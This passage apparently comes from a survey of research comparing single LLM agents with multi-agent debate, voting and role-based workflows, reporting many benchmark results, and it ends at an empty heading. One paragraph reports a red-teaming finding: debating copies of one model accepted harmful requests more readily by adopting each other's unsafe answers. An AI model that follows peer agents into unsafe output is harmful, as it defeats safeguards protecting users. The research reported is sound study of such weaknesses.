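Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue suggest how the two systems fail. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single model was right on 124 questions that the sequential group got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. This sometimes led it to an answer the single model had missed, but the group also drifted away from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, the group had the correct answer in its reasoning and then dropped it.

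### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela argue that information theory predicts a single-agent advantage. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and *M* the messages in a group. The argument has four steps:

1. The agents write their messages using only material in *C*, so *M = g(C)*, where *g* may involve some randomness.
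2. Anyone who already has *C* therefore learns nothing more about *Y* from *M*. A summary of a company's accounts can't contain more information about its debt than the accounts do.
3. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives *I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*. The quantity *I*, called mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
4. Suppose someone who sees only *M* has a good rule for choosing an answer. Someone with *C* could write the same messages, apply the same rule and make exactly the same errors. The lowest possible error rate with *C* is therefore no higher than with *M*.

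The proof is sound, but it assumes a reader who makes perfect use of the context. Real models also need to compute, and messages between agents can help with that even when they add no information, just as having the product of two large numbers written down helps anyone who can't multiply them in their head. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes a similar point about a related theorem: when all agents have the same evidence, communication adds no information, but this does not determine whether debate or voting works better for the same number of tokens. The proof by Tran and Kiela doesn't mention token budgets.

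It also requires *C* to contain everything the group knows. If agents search different documents, their messages may include facts that a single agent never saw. The workers in the sequential group could read both the original question and the messages, so they had more information than the reader in step 4, who sees only *M*.

### When the context is damaged

The theorem shows only that the full *C* is at least as informative as the messages. A model that uses its context badly is in effect reading a degraded version of *C*, which may be less informative than the messages. Groups could therefore match or beat a single model when an input is long, noisy or corrupted.

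Tran and Kiela compared a single model with a sequential group on damaged text, using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. They deleted words, masked them, replaced tokens with random ones, or added irrelevant sentences. On undamaged text, the single model scored 26.0% and the group 22.9%. The single model still led by 24.3% to 21.7% with 30% of tokens replaced, but the group led by 22.5% to 20.0% with 70% replaced. The group also led under heavy masking, by 23.1% to 22.0%, though that result is less certain. With 70% of words deleted, the single model led by 22.9% to 21.5%.

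These results support the prediction for badly corrupted text but provide little evidence about long or noisy inputs. The researchers damaged the reasoning the model had just written, not the question or any source documents. The test closest to a noisy input added irrelevant sentences, and the single model led at every level tested, with 25.6% against 23.3% after 30 extra sentences.

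## Do models reach better answers by debating one another?

In multi-agent debate, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own, whereas in a majority vote no agent sees what the others wrote. If two agents disagree, at least one is wrong, and reading each other's reasoning might show them which. The agents usually try to agree, and there is no human judge. By contrast, "debate" in AI safety research often means a contest in which two AI systems argue and a human judges them.

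### The original procedure

Most later studies test some version of the procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Several copies of a model answer the question separately.
2. The software pastes the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer.
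3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

In one of their examples, the agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one agent got this right. The other subtracted 35 in the wrong place, guessed the number of rubies and answered 225. A vote at that point would have been a tie. After reading the correct solution, the second agent used the correct number of rubies, 140, but kept part of its mistake and answered 560. In the third round it switched to 595.

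Debate can also produce a correct answer that no model gave at first, which a vote cannot do. Another question was how long a download takes if it has to restart after an interruption. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT worked out the correct answer, 160.

The original results come from GPT-3.5 and are now dated. With three agents and two rounds, debate scored 82% on arithmetic, compared with 67% for a single answer and 69% for a vote among three. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, debate scored 85%, a single answer 77% and a vote 81%. Each test had only 100 questions, so the four-point lead over voting on GSM8K could easily be chance, though the lead on arithmetic probably wasn't. Debate also used six model calls, twice as many as voting. Du and colleagues acknowledged that agents sometimes settled on a wrong answer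 and confidently affirmed it.

### The gains against stronger baselines

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) made the first broad comparison in *Should we be going MAD?*, where MAD stands for multi-agent debate. They tested several debate and non-debate methods on seven sets of questions, mainly with GPT-3.5, and no method was best on all of them. On medical exam questions, the best version of Du's procedure scored 64%, compared with 60% for a majority vote and 65% for Medprompt, a non-debate method that combines several reasoned answers. On medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the majority vote scored 78% and the debate 73%.

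Debate was very sensitive to its settings. In one design, an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" argues against it and a judge decides. This was the worst method on the medical exam until Smit and colleagues told the devil to agree 90% of the time, which made it the best. However, they had chosen that figure using a subset of the same benchmark, and a devil that nearly always agrees provides little opposition. More disagreement worked better on a set of deliberately counter-intuitive arithmetic puzzles, so a developer with a new task would not know in advance which setting to use.

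Whether debate helps also depends on the prompt. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on three reasoning tasks, with and without a worked example in the prompt. Without the example, a three-agent debate averaged 71.7% and a single agent 67.4%. With it, the debate averaged 73.9% and the single agent 75.6%. The example raised the single agent's score by about eight points and the debate's by only about two, which suggests that debate was partly making up for a weak prompt. The most common failure was what Wang and colleagues call wrong answer propagation, in which an agent that was right at first adopts a wrong answer from the others. This could happen even when most of the agents started with the right answer.

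Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked why the earlier papers had been so positive. Their paper, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, supplied the largest share of the results in the nine-study audit. They ran five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. They compared each method with a single model told to think step by step, and no method was significantly better in more than 20% of the 36 benchmark-model combinations. Debate usually beat a model that answered directly, without reasoning first, which was the weakest baseline and the one earlier papers had often used. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with a direct answer, 74.7% with Du's debate, 80.7% with one step-by-step answer and 82.1% with a vote among several.

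The comparison is a little unfair to Du's method because Zhang and colleagues did not tell its agents to think step by step. Its results improved when the researchers added that instruction.

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, treated debate as one of several ways to use extra computing on a question. Each method could use up to 16 model responses per problem. A debate could have eight agents for two rounds, four agents for four rounds, or two agents for eight rounds. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, and on 60 much harder problems from the AIME competition.

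| Model and test | Vote of 16 | 8 agents, 2 rounds | 4 agents, 4 rounds | 2 agents, 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o, MATH500 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AIME | 8.9 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o, AIME | 16.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 11.7 |

On MATH500, accuracy fell as more of the budget went to discussion and less to separate attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that debate becomes relatively more useful when problems are hard and models are weak. They suggest that on such problems the sampled answers are too scattered for a vote to find the right one, while agents reading each other's work may recognise it. When only one of four Qwen2.5-3B agents was right at the start, the group still reached the right answer 64% of the time. But on AIME, debate beat voting with the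 small model by little more than one problem out of 60, and GPT-4o did better with voting.

### Debate or vote?

In every debate of this kind, the agents answer separately before they read one another's answers, so a vote can be taken before the debate begins. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used this to separate the effect of voting from the effect of debating. They counted the votes among five agents' opening answers, let the agents debate, and counted again. The first vote therefore used less computing than the debate. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgements about which of two replies is better.

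| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Vote among five | 76.9 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| Two rounds, each agent reading only some of the others | 73.3 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| Two rounds, with a central agent merging the answers | 65.5 | 60.9 | 63.2 |

The two-round debate seems to score 4.5 points higher than a single answer, but about three points lower than the vote it started from. Longer debates lost more relative to that vote, and debates run through a central agent did worse than a single answer.

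The two-round debate scored lower than the vote on average, but across the 14 pairs of model and benchmark it was ahead in six, level in one and behind in seven. More than half of the average deficit comes from one pair, Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. These results give no reason to expect a gain from debate, but they don't show that it usually does much harm.

Choi and colleagues got similar results with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two benchmarks. On one of them, GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the two-round debate 94.0%. When they gave the 7B agents different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%) but 13 points lower on school mathematics.

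### Why talking may not move beliefs toward the truth

Choi and colleagues explain these results by modeling each agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round, every agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

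On average, three of the five answers will be right and two wrong, so the new weights are 9 and 6, and the agent's belief stays at 9/15, or 60%. It rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five are right, and falls to 7/15, or 47%, if only one is. On average, these rises and falls cancel exactly, whatever the starting weights. The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value.

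A vote can be more accurate than the average agent without any agent changing its answer. Debate can reduce that gain even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same, because agents that copy each other are more likely to make the same mistakes.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. If a correct proof persuades more often than a faulty one, beliefs should drift toward the truth, as they did in the treasure question. But in the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that these models found good reasons little more persuasive than bad ones.

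Choi and colleagues also tested two variants of debate that favored the majority answer. In one, agents kept their answer if it matched the majority's, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, raising Qwen's two-round average to about 76%, but neither beat the simple vote at 76.9%.

### When does another round help?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes debate with a simpler model that needs only two numbers. Let *a* be the chance that a round corrects an agent that was wrong, and *b* the chance that it misleads an agent that was right. If a share *p* of the agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is:

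*new p = p + a(1 − p) − bp*

The round helps only if the corrections outnumber the losses, so *a(1 − p)* must be greater than *bp*. Rearranging gives a limit on accuracy, the conformity threshold:

*p < a / (a + b)*

Suppose each round of debate corrects 30% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10% of those that are right. The share of right agents then moves toward a threshold of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, whether it starts above or below it. A group that starts at 60% gains 12 points and loses 6 in the first round, which takes it to 66%, and the second round takes it to 69.6%. A group that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 9, so it falls to 84% and then to 80.4%. The second group gets worse even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right agent is to be misled.

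The threshold is much harder for a strong model to meet because it has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. If agents are right 90% of the time, a round improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong agents at more than nine times the rate at which it misleads right ones. This fits Yang and colleagues' results, where the weak model gained on very hard problems and GPT-4o did not. To help, better prompts or training for debate would have to raise the correction rate, *a*, or lower the rate at which right agents are misled, *b*.

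Real rates are not constant, since an agent is presumably easier to sway when all its peers disagree with it. The formula also tracks the average agent's accuracy, not the accuracy of the group's vote, which can fall even while the average rises.

### A controlled test

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi) compared debate with voting in a controlled experiment on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used 29% fewer tokens. The difference is too small to show that voting is better, but the experiment makes it unlikely that debate is better by more than about 3.5 points.

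Debate had a much clearer effect on agreement. The debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 41 of the 250 questions (16.4%), compared with six (2.4%) for five independent answers. Anyone who trusts unanimous answers would therefore be misled far more often after a debate.

The experiment also included a placebo, in which the software replaced each message from another agent with an answer to a different question. These debates scored 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real ones, so the content of the messages seems to have contributed very little for this model. But the model is small and dates from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of the messages.

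Models can use fewer calls by debating only when the first answer looks doubtful. *Debate Only When Necessary*, a 2025 paper, tested this on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Debating every question took six calls per question and scored 70.74%, the same as a single response. Debating only when the model's confidence was low took an average of 2.53 calls and scored 71.18%. This used less than half as many calls, but accuracy was less than half a percentage point higher than with a single response.

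### Different models, outside checks and private evidence

In theory, debate helps more if the agents make different mistakes, if something outside the debate can check their answers, or if each agent knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists all three as ways debate might improve answers, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Different models.** In the original study, ChatGPT solved 14 of 20 school mathematics problems alone and Bard solved 11, while the two together solved 17. The result is promising, but the sample is tiny. Zhang and colleagues later had each agent use either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random for each reply. With Du's procedure, the mixed group averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, against 74.3% for debates using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for those using only Llama. They report that mixed groups also beat the average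 of the two models reasoning alone. But GPT-4o-mini, clearly the better of the two, averaged 77.0% when reasoning step by step on its own, slightly more than the mixed debate.

Other studies also suggest that mixing models in a debate helps the weaker ones more than the strongest. Wang and colleagues found that weaker models improved over the rounds when they debated with a stronger one. When the prompt included worked examples, however, the best mixed group scored 78.7%, barely above the 78.6% its strongest member scored alone. Yang and colleagues found that mixed groups usually scored lower on MATH500 than their best member.

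Mixing different models did help with safety. Yang and colleagues also tested whether harmful requests could get past the agents. Copies of one model were more vulnerable when they debated than a single model answering alone, because they tended to adopt each other's unsafe but helpful answers. In mixed groups, agents adopted each other's refusals, and the success rate of attacks gradually fell.

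Choi and colleagues simulated an ideal outside checker by freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the vote. This method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key, but it shows how much accuracy can improve when correct answers are protected from change. A checker that blocked nine in ten harmful changes and allowed all the good ones would cut *b* from 0.1 to 0.01, raising the limit from 75% to 97%.

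In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the debate system AgentVerse scored 85.6% on the programming benchmark HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78.1% for a single step-by-step answer. But AgentVerse could run its code and the single model could not, so the gain may come more from the test runs than from the discussion. A fair comparison would let the single model run its code too.

Agents can learn new facts from each other's messages only if they start with different ones. The hidden-profile task in *PACE* split the decisive facts among the agents. Debate beat a vote among agents given the same split of facts, but it still did worse than random guessing.

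### Other designs and newer models

Most of this evidence concerns one kind of debate, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote decides the final answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a July 2026 survey of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled on this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

Debate methods differ in what they instruct agents to do. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that both common approaches give agents the wrong incentives. Agents told to win have a reason to send misleading messages, while agents told to reach consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Their alternative asks agents to supply truthful information that the others lack, and it beat earlier debate methods at finding errors when the two agents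 were different models. In *M3MAD-Bench*, a January 2026 benchmark, cooperative debate worked better than adversarial debate. Du's method beat single-answer baselines on most of the benchmark's datasets, while designs that forced agents to disagree sometimes did worse than those baselines.

Results remain divided on whether debate works better than self-correction. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) conclude that copies of one model do better when each corrects its own answers alone than when they debate without guidance. In mathematics, however, Yang and colleagues had found that debate did better than repeated self-correction.

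Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent evidence in *Compositional RL*. They compared twelve ways of combining models on twelve datasets, using five pools of models, one of which consisted of three frontier proprietary models. Debate was one of the two methods that most often came first. Combining models helped most consistently in coding and least in answering factual questions, which was the weakest area for four of the five pools.

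The agents here were different models, which is when debate can help most. But none of the twelve methods was a plain majority vote, so the ranking doesn't show whether the frontier models would have done as well by voting.

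## Do assigned roles and company-style workflows help?

Role-based frameworks give each agent a different job, often with a title from an ordinary company, whereas in most debates every agent has the same job. Four frameworks from 2023 made the idea popular. CAMEL pairs a "user" agent that gives instructions with an "assistant" that carries them out. ChatDev imitates a software firm, with a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester who talk in a set order. MetaGPT also turns the working procedures of a human team into a workflow for agents. AutoGen is a toolkit for building conversations between developer-defined agents.

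### One request, five job titles

Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a restaurant bill and adds a 15% tip, calculated before tax. In a company-style workflow, the request might pass through five agents:

1. The manager turns the request into a list of requirements.
2. The architect decides which functions the program needs.
3. The programmer writes the code.
4. The reviewer reads the code and asks for changes.
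5. The tester runs the program and reports any errors to the programmer.

If the manager writes only "add a 15% tip" in the list, the programmer may well calculate the tip on the total including tax. The tester works from the same list, so the program passes. A single agent would still have the user's own words in its context.

A job title combines several changes, and most of them don't require a second agent:

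| What the role changes | In the tester's case | Can a single agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The prompt begins "You are an experienced tester" | Yes |
| Procedure | Somebody has to test the code before delivery | Yes, as a step in its instructions |
| Tools | The tester can run code | Yes |
| Permissions | The tester can't edit the code it tests | Only if the software changes its permissions between steps |
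| Context | The tester hasn't seen the programmer's reasoning | No |

A comparison between a whole company of agents and a bare model can't show which of these changes made the difference.

### Gains that shrank as models improved

The impressive early results came from models that are now several generations old. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the original ChatGPT results with new runs of the same set-ups on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Self-collaboration, in the second row, is a framework with an analyst, a coder and a tester. The third row is Du and colleagues' debate procedure. All scores are percentages.

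| System and test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT group | Gemini alone | Gemini group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 | 87.7 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP (programming) | 52.2 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Debate, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77 | 85 | 93.8 | 94.6 |

With Gemini, no group gained more than three points, and on HumanEval's 164 problems three points is about five problems. (The original MetaGPT figures need some caution, because Gao and colleagues print the gain as 10.7 points while the two scores differ by 20.7.)

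Some of this decline was inevitable, since a model that is already right 90% of the time can't gain 20 points. But the groups also fixed a smaller share of the stronger models' errors. Self-collaboration removed about a third of ChatGPT's errors on MBPP but only 6% of Gemini's.

Gao and colleagues found that the single agent and the group were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions. Moving from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash increased the number of questions that both got right but hardly changed the number that only one got right. They conclude that the hardest step in a task limits both systems. If the model can't do that step, assigning it to an agent with a suitable title doesn't help.

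Extra roles sometimes made results worse. In one coding task, the analyst and the tester raised so many unnecessary special cases, such as strings of only spaces, that the coder failed a problem it might otherwise have solved.

The groups also used between 2 and 22 times as many output tokens as a single agent across nine datasets. The exception on accuracy was AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the study, where groups consistently did better. This fits Lattimer and colleagues' more recent finding that a phased team far outscored independent agents on very hard mathematics. On AIME, however, the group wrote 11 times as many tokens as the single agent and read 220 times as many. With that many tokens, the single agent could also have answered each problem many times and put its answers to a vote.

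### Six workflows under one set of rules

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, rebuilt six published workflows inside one test system, BenchAgent, so that all used the same model (GPT-4.1, from April 2025), tools and scoring. They ran each workflow three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks.

| System | Organization | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
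| Single agent | One agent with tools | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | Many expert prompts, answers merged | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | Mathematician, logician and critical thinker take turns | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| Debate | Two identical agents and an aggregator | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | A controller divides the task among executors | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | An instructor and an assistant | 68.6% | 7,700 |
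| AutoGen | A writer with tools and a critic without | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Five of the six workflows trailed the single agent, by 1.7 to 8.8 points, and they did so in every run. But Fu and colleagues matched the number of steps an agent could take in one run, not the total tokens. The three weakest workflows used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so they may have lost partly because they did less work. That doesn't explain why ChatEval and debate also lost.

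The workflows were also small reconstructions. The "AutoGen" workflow had one writer and one critic, but developers can build many other systems with the toolkit. CAMEL's two agents could talk for at most three rounds and had no tools until the final step.

EvoAgent, the only winner, isn't much like a company-style workflow. For each question, it starts with three prompts, for a mathematician, a logician and a problem-solver, and has a model combine and alter them until there are 16. It ranks the candidates by how well their answers agree and merges the answers of five. This is close to a majority vote with varied personas, and because Fu and colleagues didn't test a plain vote, it's unknown how much the personas contributed. About two-thirds of the net gain came from a single benchmark, the reasoning test BBH. The recorded token use seems low for so many candidates, and Fu and colleagues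 didn't correct for missing usage records.

The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. All six workflows beat the single agent on the programming test MBPP. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, ChatEval scored 85% and the single agent 63%. But on AIME, ChatEval scored 4% and the single agent 49%.

ChatEval's records from one run on GSM8K suggest how a panel of experts can lose accuracy. Among 371 questions, the mathematician's first answer was right on 350, but the final answer was right on only 320. The later steps corrected 6 of the 21 wrong answers (29%) and changed 36 of the 350 right ones to wrong ones (10%). Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for debate, a process with those rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about 74% of the answers are right at the start, and here 94% were. Not all of the new errors came from experts persuading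 one another. In one case, the mathematician correctly answered that 12 pieces of fruit were left and the last expert to speak agreed, but the system still submitted 10.

A chain of command may not help either. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found that flat teams tended to do better than hierarchical ones on four sets of questions about common sense and social reasoning.

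### A team assembled at run time

Fu and colleagues also ran 165 tasks from GAIA, the benchmark of web searches and tool use. On these tasks the "single agent" could call a search helper, so it was technically a small centralized system. It scored 37.6%. Of the six workflows, Jarvis scored highest, at 46.7%, and the others scored between 35.8% and 39.4%.

A seventh system, Claude Code in its "agent teams" mode, did far better, solving 66.7% of the tasks. It created agents and messages as it went, and recorded about 53,000 tokens per task, against 460,000 for the single agent. The underlying model was the same version of GPT-4.1. Claude Code's records label the agents "sonnet", the name of a Claude model, but the researchers had redirected the requests to GPT-4.1 and confirmed this with the provider.

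Almost everything else was different, including the surrounding software, the execution limits and the way tasks were grouped into batches. Fu and colleagues therefore treat the result as a separate case study. It includes no single-agent run of Claude Code, so the gain could come from the team or from better software around the model. The team also had named planner, solver, verifier and writer roles, so it wasn't entirely improvised.

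Oddly, the Claude Code team also solved a higher share of the harder tasks (about 70%) than of the easiest ones (60%), while every other system did much worse as the tasks got harder. This result comes from only one run, so it needs repeating.

Changing the model had about as large an effect as changing the software. BenchAgent's ordinary single agent solved about 65% of the tasks with the newer model GLM-5 and 31% with the smaller Qwen3-32B. With Qwen3-32B, all six workflows did worse than the single agent, including Jarvis, which solved 26%.

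### One agent playing every role

A more direct test keeps the workflow but removes the separate agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) had one model play every role in a single conversation. When it was the reviewer's turn, for example, the software added the reviewer's instructions to the end of the conversation and the model continued from there.

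They first prove that a single model will produce the same output as a separate agent if it sees exactly what that agent would have seen and the software picks its words by the same rule. This is nearly true by definition. The experiments are more informative because the single conversation kept all the earlier text, so the reviewer could read everything the programmer had written.

Xu and colleagues tested workflows designed automatically by two programs, AFlow and their own OneFlow, using GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Over six benchmarks, AFlow's workflows averaged 78.9% with separate agents and 77.7% in one conversation, while OneFlow's averaged about 79% both ways. A single step-by-step answer averaged 75.3%. The extra steps therefore seem to have helped, though they also used more computing. Dividing them among separate agents added little or nothing. The clearest exception was AFlow on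 HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, where it scored 72.1% with separate agents and 68.4% in one conversation.

One conversation should also take less computation, because a model can store and reuse its work on text it has already read. If a task is 1,000 tokens long and three roles each write 500, separate agents that each receive all the earlier text read 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, or 4,500 in total. A single agent has only 2,000 new tokens to read.

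With GPT-4o mini, Xu and colleagues could only estimate this saving, at roughly a third of the total cost for AFlow and a fifth for OneFlow. When they measured running time with the open model Qwen3 8B, it barely changed. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds instead of 55.0, and OneFlow's took 4.8 instead of 4.3. Accuracy on HumanEval rose slightly for OneFlow and by almost four points for AFlow.

The same study tested a method that changes only the personas, by asking one model to imagine several experts within a single answer. With Qwen3 8B, this method scored 84.7% on HumanEval, compared with 83.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It solved two more problems but used 11 times as much text. Changing the personas alone therefore seems to add very little.

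### Replacing subagents with skills

Companies that deploy agents have run into similar problems. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), Diane Sarkis advises them to merge many of their subagents back into one main agent. She describes businesses that give every department its own subagent, so the system copies the organization chart. One company's customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialist subagents, which slowed its replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

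The recommended replacement is a single agent with skills, which are instructions that the agent loads only when a task needs them. For example, an agent handling a refund would read the refund procedure instead of passing the customer to a refund specialist. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, this design frequently produced better work than a team of subagents or one very long prompt, and it often cost less per task. Newer models no longer needed much of the old structure.

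KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the article, adds that one customer measured the alternative at roughly twice the speed of its multi-agent version. It also attributes failures to departments that build overlapping subagents, add rules to a shared prompt until the rules contradict each other, and test their own part while nobody measures the overall result. The customers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how well the two designs were matched.

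Anthropic still recommends subagents when an agent's context is overloaded, when work can be done in parallel, or when one agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions, none of which depends on assigning job titles. Willison sees the main value of subagents in protecting the main agent's context, and thinks that agent can review its own work if it has enough tokens left. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code adds that subagents can enforce constraints, whereas a persona is only an instruction that the model may not follow.

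Graham Neubig, who works on the open-source coding-agent framework OpenHands, made a similar case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were current models. His example is CodeR, in which a manager plans a software repair, a second agent reproduces the bug, a third finds the faulty files, a fourth edits them and a verifier answers yes or no. The verifier can't search the files before it decides, because only another agent has that tool. Neubig also objects that summaries lose detail and that several agents mean more code to maintain.

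Neubig's alternative was one capable model with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. The difficult part was handling the instructions. Developers could combine all the prompts, at the risk of distracting the model, or have the software retrieve the relevant ones, which is close to what skills now do. Neubig makes two exceptions, for agents that hold privileged information and for agents that represent different people. In both cases, the purpose of the design is to keep the agents separate.

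OpenHands has also published evidence in favor of groups. In its tests, a single agent stopped improving after a certain number of steps, even with a larger budget. It repeated itself, reopened earlier decisions or broke working code. Groups kept improving when their subtasks were independent and each agent worked in isolation.

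## Which tasks favour a team and which favour a single agent?

The OpenHands results suggest that the kind of task matters. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines this on a much larger scale, comparing single agents with teams on six benchmarks. The paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is a revised version of a December 2025 preprint.

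### The experiment

The study tested a single agent and four team structures: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. It used nine models, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The first version covered 180 configurations, each consisting of one model in one structure on one benchmark, across four benchmarks. The revision added 80 configurations on two more benchmarks.

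On each benchmark, every configuration had the same tools and task prompts. Teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the structure called for one. Kim and colleagues say they also matched the maximum number of iterations (turns of the agent loop) and the average number of reasoning tokens, but the match seems only approximate. Their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, a decentralized team 27 and a centralized team 45. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns and centralized teams 27.7. The two had almost the same success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so centralized teams must have used more tokens overall. Extra computing may therefore explain part of any team's gain, but not why a team would do worse than a single agent.

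The table shows average success rates in percent. For the last two benchmarks, these are plain averages over the nine models with listed scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralized) | about 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding and combining facts from several websites | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralized) | about 21 (independent) |
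| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralized) | about 56 (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralized) |

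Teams did far better than the single agent in finance and far worse in crafting. On the other benchmarks, the best team scored within about four points of the single agent. The independent team did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but its agents did not vote, so its poor scores are not evidence against majority voting.

Kim and colleagues give most results as relative changes. Central coordination raised finance scores by 80.8% (28 percentage points), and decentralized coordination raised web browsing scores by 9.2% (3 points). In crafting, teams scored 39% to 70% lower (22 to 40 points). The largest loss was therefore bigger than the largest gain in percentage points, but smaller in relative terms. Relative changes mislead most when the starting score is very low. GPT-5 nano repaired one of 20 programs alone and seven of 20 in a centralized team, a 600% gain from six extra repairs.

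### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The traces from the two benchmarks show how differently the work divides. A single agent had failed to cover one finance question fully. In the centralized team, one agent took news and regulation, another took the filings, and a third looked at the effects on the business. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

On a crafting task, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the item. In the team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs were quick lookups, so assigning them and reporting back took more effort than doing them.

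Crafting also changes the inventory at every step. Two agents making different parts from the same small pile of wood can each have a sensible plan and still use wood the other was counting on. By contrast, a finance agent can read a filing without changing it for the other agents.

Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, but finance and crafting scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. They conclude that the important factor is whether the steps depend on each other. This is plausible, but the single agent succeeded on 57% of crafting tasks and only 35% of finance questions, so a team had less room to improve in crafting.

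### The 45% threshold

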